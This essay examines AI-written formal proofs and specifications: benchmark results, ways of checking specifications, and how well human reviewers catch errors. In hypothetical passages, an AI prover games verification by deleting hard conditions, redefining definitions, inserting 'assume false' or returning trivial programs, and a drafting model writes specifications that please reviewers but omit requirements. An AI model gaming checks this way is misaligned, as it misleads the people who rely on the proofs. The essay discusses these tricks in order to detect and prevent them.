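| Set of tasks | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed the hidden tests |
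|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming exercises | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| Competition problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

Roughly one in eight verified programs therefore failed the tests. Vempaty and colleagues warn that some failures may come from the tests or from the translation of the programs out of Dafny.

Many programs that passed the hidden tests had poor specifications. Of the 1,316 verified competition programs that passed, only 535 also passed a set of checks that included running the specification on correct and incorrect outputs. In most cases the code was better than its specification, probably because the model had read the task in English.

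Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced an earlier method, in which a model writes Dafny code as a step towards Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for a standard set of short tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a condition that the result must meet. Dafny had checked that these programs would finish and would avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list. Of all attempts, 92.6% passed the standard tests and 77.4% passed a harder set, so the model usually wrote working code even though its proofs covered almost none of the task.

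*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) uses specifications from many sources, some translated by machine. Among the successful outputs that the researchers inspected by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poorly translated ones. These percentages are rough because they inspected five outputs for each combination of language and source. Models often wrote trivial programs when the specification allowed it.

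Machines wrote many of the specifications in these studies. The failure rates might be lower when people who know a system well write the specification, as the experience with HACL* suggests. The rates could still be serious for a long specification that nobody has tested.

A restricted prover would do worse than these models where the specification has gaps, because it would lack both the English description and any knowledge of what people usually want from a program. Given the weak sorting specification from earlier, it might well return 0, 1, 2 and so on. A general model would recognise the task and write a proper sorting function, unless it had been trained to look for the easiest acceptable program.

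Testing a restricted prover's code also gives evidence about the specification. If the code passes a varied set of tests, the specification probably contained what the prover needed, because the prover had no other source. When a general model writes good code from a bad specification, testing the code gives no evidence about the specification. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about evidence applies here too. The restricted prover's mistakes should also be easier to notice, since a program that always returns 0, for example, fails almost any test.

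### Checking which theorem the machine proved

Before people examine a specification, they need to know that the machine proved that specification and not a weaker one. The Dafny training experiment compared the conditions in the finished file with those in the original and rejected the program if they differed. This catches a prover that deletes a difficult condition, but comparing only the conditions could miss a change to a definition they use. For example, if a condition requires the output to be "sorted", the prover could redefine "sorted" so that every list qualifies, without changing the text of the condition. People therefore have to prevent changes to the definitions too, as Lean's stricter procedure does by keeping the theorem in a trusted file.

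The next check is whether the proofs use only assumptions from a permitted list. A prover that may add "assume false" to a program can prove anything, because every statement follows from a false one. A tool can search for such commands and for any axiom that isn't on the list. It should also confirm that the build checks every proof, which would have exposed the skipped modules in libcrux. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the verification tools something false to see whether they reject it, a test that detected the fault in IronFleet's build tool.

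None of this shows that the permitted assumptions are true. Everyone assumed, at least implicitly, that Lean's runtime was correct, and it had a fault. One of the mistakes Kobeissi describes was a wrong description of multiplication in the digital signature standard ML-DSA. It undermined proofs that assumed how certain processor instructions behave.

### Checking the specification itself

A program can quickly detect a specification that requires nothing. Vempaty and colleagues check for at least one postcondition that mentions a definition from the specification file, which takes less than a hundredth of a second. In an early version of their system, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed this check. The check can reject a good postcondition that uses no such definition, and it accepts one whose definition is always true.

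Other systems look for conditions that are always true. *ExVerus* (2026) asked a language model five times whether a specification made its task trivial and took a majority vote. These checks find trivial specifications, but weak ones are more common. *Re:Form* (2025), in which a model wrote the specifications, counted 60 weak specifications and four trivial ones in an analysis of failures.

People should also check that the specification permits at least one input and accepts some output for it. If its conditions on the input contradict each other, every program meets the specification, because there is no input on which to fail. One example is enough for this check, but it doesn't show whether the specification also accepts bad outputs.

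Engineers can look for gaps in a specification by trying to verify programs they know to be wrong. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that randomly disables parts of a program and runs the verifier again. If the altered program passes, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification omits something. The tool found a gap in IronFleet's specification, but for one of the three functions they tested, it needed an average of 8,015 attempts. It had to make matching changes in two layers of the system before the verifier would accept the result.

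An AI prover could make this check much more practical, because it could repair the proof after each deliberate change. People could also use its tendency to find loopholes to test the specification, by asking it for the simplest program that meets the specification. But the specification may still allow a bad program that the prover fails to verify. People also have to think of the bad programs that matter, or at least recognise them when the prover finds them.

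Running the specification on examples takes less work. If a specification can judge whether an output is acceptable, engineers can check that it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. Decompressing 0 would have exposed libcrux's mistake. The seL4 team did something similar on a larger scale when they ran the Haskell prototype on a simulated machine. Klein and colleagues report that part of Iguana, an existing embedded operating system, ran on it. This tested the executable specification and the design directly, but the abstract specification only indirectly, through the refinement proof. Examples also miss any requirement that nobody thought to include in them.

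Proving a general property of a specification covers every case at once. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single request could move the counter to any value. Even someone who has never read the specification can see that it is wrong if one request can move the counter from 0 to 5.

General properties can have gaps too. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for files under a gigabyte. A newer version, in slides from June 2026 (Lean, 2026), covers files up to a size limit that the caller chooses. A pair of programs that copied the file unchanged in both directions would satisfy either version without compressing anything. The round-trip theorem alone also doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files. lean-zip has other protection, since it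 also has proofs about the compression format and passed zlib's test suite.

The last check is to have someone else write a second specification without seeing the first. A machine can then try to prove that each implies the other. If one writer of a sorting specification forgets that the output must contain each value the right number of times, the proof fails in one direction, and an input such as [1, 0, 1] gives a counterexample. The two writers then have to decide which version is right. Fonseca and colleagues similarly recommend that people who did not write a specification build the tests for it.

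Having a second person write a specification restores some of the redundancy lost when a machine writes the code. For a system like seL4, a second abstract specification might take another four person-months. That would raise the earlier estimate of 2.7 person-years of human work to about three, plus the time needed to resolve disagreements, which is still modest compared with eleven person-years of proof. But two people who trained together or read the same manual can make the same mistake. If neither thinks about timing leaks, both specifications will omit them, and the machine will prove that the two agree.

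## Whether machines should help write the specification

If machines did all the proving, the only work left to people would be writing and checking specifications, and the amount of verified software would depend on how fast they could do it. A second, independent specification would add to that work. At seL4's pace, the specification for a million lines of C would take about 39 person-years. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, so its specification would take about 1,560. Kleppmann guessed that a few hundred people can write formal proofs. If 300 people could write specifications of this kind, Linux would occupy all of them for just over five years.

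The total is not absurd for such an important program. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2008 estimate that Linux had taken 7,500 person-years to develop. The shortage of trained people is a bigger obstacle than the cost, so developers are tempted to let machines write specifications too.

Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* identifies a different bottleneck, the dozens of incompatible formal models of C that researchers have produced. Because of them, projects can rarely combine their proofs. A shared model would also save specification work, because people would have to check it only once.

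### Who should write it

Miranda would have people decide what to prove and let machines write the proofs. Someone who relies on a machine's proof still has to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. Miranda doubts that people can delegate deciding what they want, because wanting "isn't obviously a thing you can outsource", though he doesn't know whether machines could learn to do it.

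*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more open to machine help. It expects AI to help people write and improve specifications, but people must still know what they want the software to do. This is hardest to know for old software. Finance and government still depend on programs in COBOL, a language from 1959, and the people who wrote those programs may have left long ago. A machine could draft a specification from the code, but it would describe the program's mistakes along with its purpose.

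Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to draft most of *VeriContest*, a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. They wrote the specifications, code and proofs for 91 problems themselves. The agent drafted the other 915, and at least two experts reviewed each problem.

In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri argues that language models can already write specifications at every level of formality, and that automated measures judge specifications at least as well as experts do. He adds that existing systems have turned informal prose into verified code. He still sees a role for people, and reports that developers did significantly better on benchmark problems when they formalised their intent interactively. His open problems include scaling beyond benchmarks and deciding which questions are worth a user's time.

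*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems whose safety guarantees rest on a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the system against both. People could write the specification by hand, a machine could learn it from data, or developers could combine the two. A learned specification might, for example, predict which outcomes people would call harmful. The prover could then work without a model of people, but the theorem would contain one, and a proof could not reveal errors in that model.

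Miranda's view fits the proposed division of labour as it stands. If people only review drafts, a machine that understands English has to work alongside the restricted prover.

### How well models write specifications

To score a specification, researchers need some way to decide whether it is right. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, gave models English descriptions of 189 small programming problems and compared their Lean specifications with hand-checked ones. Each specification has a precondition P, which says what inputs are allowed, and a postcondition Q for the output. If P′ and Q′ are the model's versions, four statements must hold:

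- P implies P′, so the model's version allows every valid input.
- P′ implies P, so it allows no others.
- P and Q′ together imply Q, so every output it accepts for a valid input is correct.
- P and Q together imply Q′, so it accepts every correct output.

In one problem, a function must remove the element at position k from an array, counting from 0. The correct precondition is that k is smaller than the array's length. If a model writes "smaller than the length minus one", the function can't be used to remove the last element. If it writes "smaller than the length plus one", the function has to remove an element that doesn't exist when k equals the length.

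A program first tries to prove these statements. When it cannot, it checks them on test cases and random inputs, so a specification that passes has usually been tested rather than proved.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test on 161 problems from HumanEval, a standard collection of small programming tasks. The model had to prove its specification equivalent to a hidden, hand-written reference. The best system succeeded on three problems.

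In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters used three coding agents to audit CLEVER and found that 80 of its 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Another 13 problems had English descriptions with more than one defensible reading, so a model could fail by choosing a different reading from the reference. The equivalence test can also pass bad specifications. It checks whether exactly the same programs meet a model's specification and the reference, so if no program can meet either, they count as equivalent however much they differ.

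*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests specifications without equivalence proofs. Its benchmark, COINS, inserts a known input and output into the specification, and a language model tries to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts them. The model also tries to prove that the specification accepts wrong outputs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 of 164 specifications (28%) passing. But when the same model tried to prove that specifications written and reviewed by experts accepted all the correct outputs, it proved this for only 50. Gemini's score therefore reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of its specifications.

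In VeriContest, a tool turns most postconditions into ordinary programs and runs them on right and wrong answers. Experts judge the rest. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) instead tests specifications against 1,403 correct and incorrect programs.

| Benchmark | Model | Specifications judged correct | Programs proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, one attempt | o3 | 52.3% | 4.9% |
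| CLEVER in 2025, ten minutes per problem | Best system for each task | 1.9%, including the equivalence proof | 8.7% |
| COINS | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 28.1% | Not tested |
| VeriContest, one attempt | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 13.8% |
| CLEVER in the 2026 audit | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 89.7% of the 78 usable problems |
| CLEVER in the 2026 audit | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 92.3% of the 78 usable problems |

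In the audit, the agents themselves judged whether a specification was faithful to the English description, and the auditors inspected Claude's work by hand. In each agent's specification score, a problem counts as solved if any of the agent's two or three runs succeeded.

With one attempt, models wrote correct specifications between four and eleven times as often as correct proofs. Proving is therefore harder than specifying for a model without feedback, but feedback helps a great deal. On 200 VeriContest problems, GPT-5.5's success at proving rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten, because the verifier reported what was wrong each time. A model gets no such report when it misreads the English while writing a specification. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), on a language for describing system designs, points out that parsers and type checkers miss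 such errors. On small functions, the agents in the audit scored close to the maximum on both tasks.

These results are weak evidence of how well models would specify a kernel. The median specification is four lines long in Verina and 26 in VeriContest, while the abstract specification of the seL4 kernel is 4,900 lines long. Ye and colleagues rewrote many of the English descriptions because the originals were too short or ambiguous to write specifications from. The models therefore started after people had decided what each function should do, which is much of the work on a real project.

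### Help that needs only the formal text

A machine can find some mistakes in a specification without knowing what its author intended. Suppose the author of the sorting specification means "if 0 < i < n, then R<sub>i−1</sub> ≤ R<sub>i</sub>" for every i, but writes "0 < i < n and R<sub>i−1</sub> ≤ R<sub>i</sub>". The condition is now false when i = 0, so no output can meet it. A restricted prover could return a formal disproof here too. Similar mistakes, with "and" in place of "if", appeared in 15 of CLEVER's flawed references.

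Missing brackets caused mistakes in 12 references. For example, an author might want the output to have length n and, if the list isn't empty, to begin with the smallest value. Without brackets around the second part, Lean reads this as "if the output has length n and the list isn't empty, then the output begins with the smallest value", so any output of the wrong length passes. A machine could report that the specification accepts an empty list as the sorted version of [7, 3, 9], and a person would see the mistake at once.

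Two studies suggest that proving alone exposes only some specification errors. When Claude tried to prove programs correct against CLEVER's references, it objected to 44 of the 81 entries with a flawed reference or helper definition. For 34 of the other 37, it proved a program correct against the flawed text. *AuXSpec* (2026) found 14 specification errors in 300 problems by combining human review with attempted proofs. The proof attempts exposed five of the errors. For the other nine, the wrong statement had already been proved.

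A machine that works only from the formal text will also report many things that are not mistakes. The seL4 team, for example, deliberately left open in its abstract specification which thread runs next. A tool that listed every open choice in the specification's 4,900 lines would make the few that matter hard to find. It could report only the choices that break a property people had listed, but ranking the others by importance requires some knowledge of what the system is for.

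The two kinds of help are distinct when the task is finding a specification's consequences, but harder to separate when someone has to choose which consequences to show. A restricted prover could do all of the finding, but people would have to supply the criteria for choosing or accept long lists.

Both humans and machines could contribute knowledge of attackers to a specification. A prover could have found seL4's deletion channel from the formal text, but not timing leaks through the cache, because the formal model has no cache. Adding one requires knowledge of processors and published attacks, much of which a machine could learn from technical documents that contain little about how people think. But deciding how much a secret is worth, or anticipating that an employee will reveal a password, requires knowledge of people.

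None of these benchmarks tests whether models can write a threat model. Yang and colleagues deliberately leave runtime errors and memory layout out of their specifications, though attackers often exploit both. The high scores in the audit are evidence that models can formalise a clear request, but not that they can identify what an attacker might do.

Developers could keep the prover restricted and have a general model write the drafts, so that the prover sees only the approved formal text. If the prover also writes code, it might solve fewer problems this way, since GPT-5.5 solved 97.5% of VeriContest problems from the English description but 77.4% from the specification alone. Xie and colleagues attribute part of the drop to unfamiliar notation. For example, models used number types in the program that exist only in proofs. Training could probably reduce that part of the drop.

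The greater difficulty is that people, not a proof checker, judge a draft specification. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about work that merely looks good therefore applies fully to the drafting model. That model could produce a specification that reviewers like but that omits something important, and restricting the prover would not prevent this.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

A short specification can still be hard to read. A seL4 security theorem depends on about a thousand definitions, and a reviewer who misunderstands one of them may misunderstand the theorem.

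The most discouraging evidence comes from *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), which tested 62 people on constraints written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time. Participants had to decide whether each set of constraints would keep a player safe in a simple capture-the-flag game and let it complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They leaned towards calling specifications valid, so they did better on the good ones than on the bad ones. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, and those who already knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. Theorems about kernels use other notations, and their reviewers have more time, but the same tendency to approve could lead reviewers to accept faulty machine drafts.

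In the user study in *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the notation rated 70 pairs of functions and specifications. They rated the tool's specifications about as highly as the reference ones. The ratings cannot show whether the tool writes specifications as well as the people who wrote the references or whether the students could not tell the difference.

Expert review does better but still misses errors. In *AuXSpec*, the human review found 12 of the 14 known errors, including three of the five (60%) that proof attempts exposed. If it found 60% of all errors, there were about 20 in total, and about six remain undiscovered. This estimate is very rough because the numbers are small and the two methods may tend to find different errors.

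VeriContest is the closest test of having machines draft specifications and people review them. After experts reviewed the specifications, tests exposed 60 postconditions that accepted wrong answers, about 7% of those the testing tool could run. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the value is absent. The specification did not rule out negative positions other than −1, so it accepted [−9, −8].

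Human-written specifications are not obviously safer than machine-drafted ones. CLEVER's annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing each other's, and about half of the specifications were arguably wrong. This doesn't show that machine drafts with expert review are seven times as reliable, because the audit of CLEVER was far more thorough than the testing of VeriContest. None of these studies made a fair comparison, in which some experts would write specifications, others would review machine drafts of the same ones, and both sets would go through the same checks.

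People and Claude do seem to make different mistakes. In the CLEVER audit, 48 of the 80 flawed references had slips in how people expressed an idea in Lean, like the missing brackets. Claude's mistakes were almost all about meaning, and most were missing constraints. A reviewer can find a slip by reading carefully, but finding a missing constraint means thinking of something that isn't there. Reviewing machine drafts may therefore require more of the author's knowledge, especially for security, where the missing condition may concern a channel nobody has considered.

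People who approve a finished draft of the specification instead of writing it themselves may also skip much of the thinking about the design. Engineers at Amazon's cloud business reported that formal verification forced them to think more clearly about their designs, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*.

Machine drafting may also save little labour. CLEVER's annotators needed 40 minutes per specification for writing and review together. If a machine wrote the draft and two people, the number VeriContest required, each reviewed it for 15 minutes, human time would fall to 30 minutes. But 15 minutes was evidently too short to catch CLEVER's mistakes. If each reviewer took 20 minutes, the saving would disappear.
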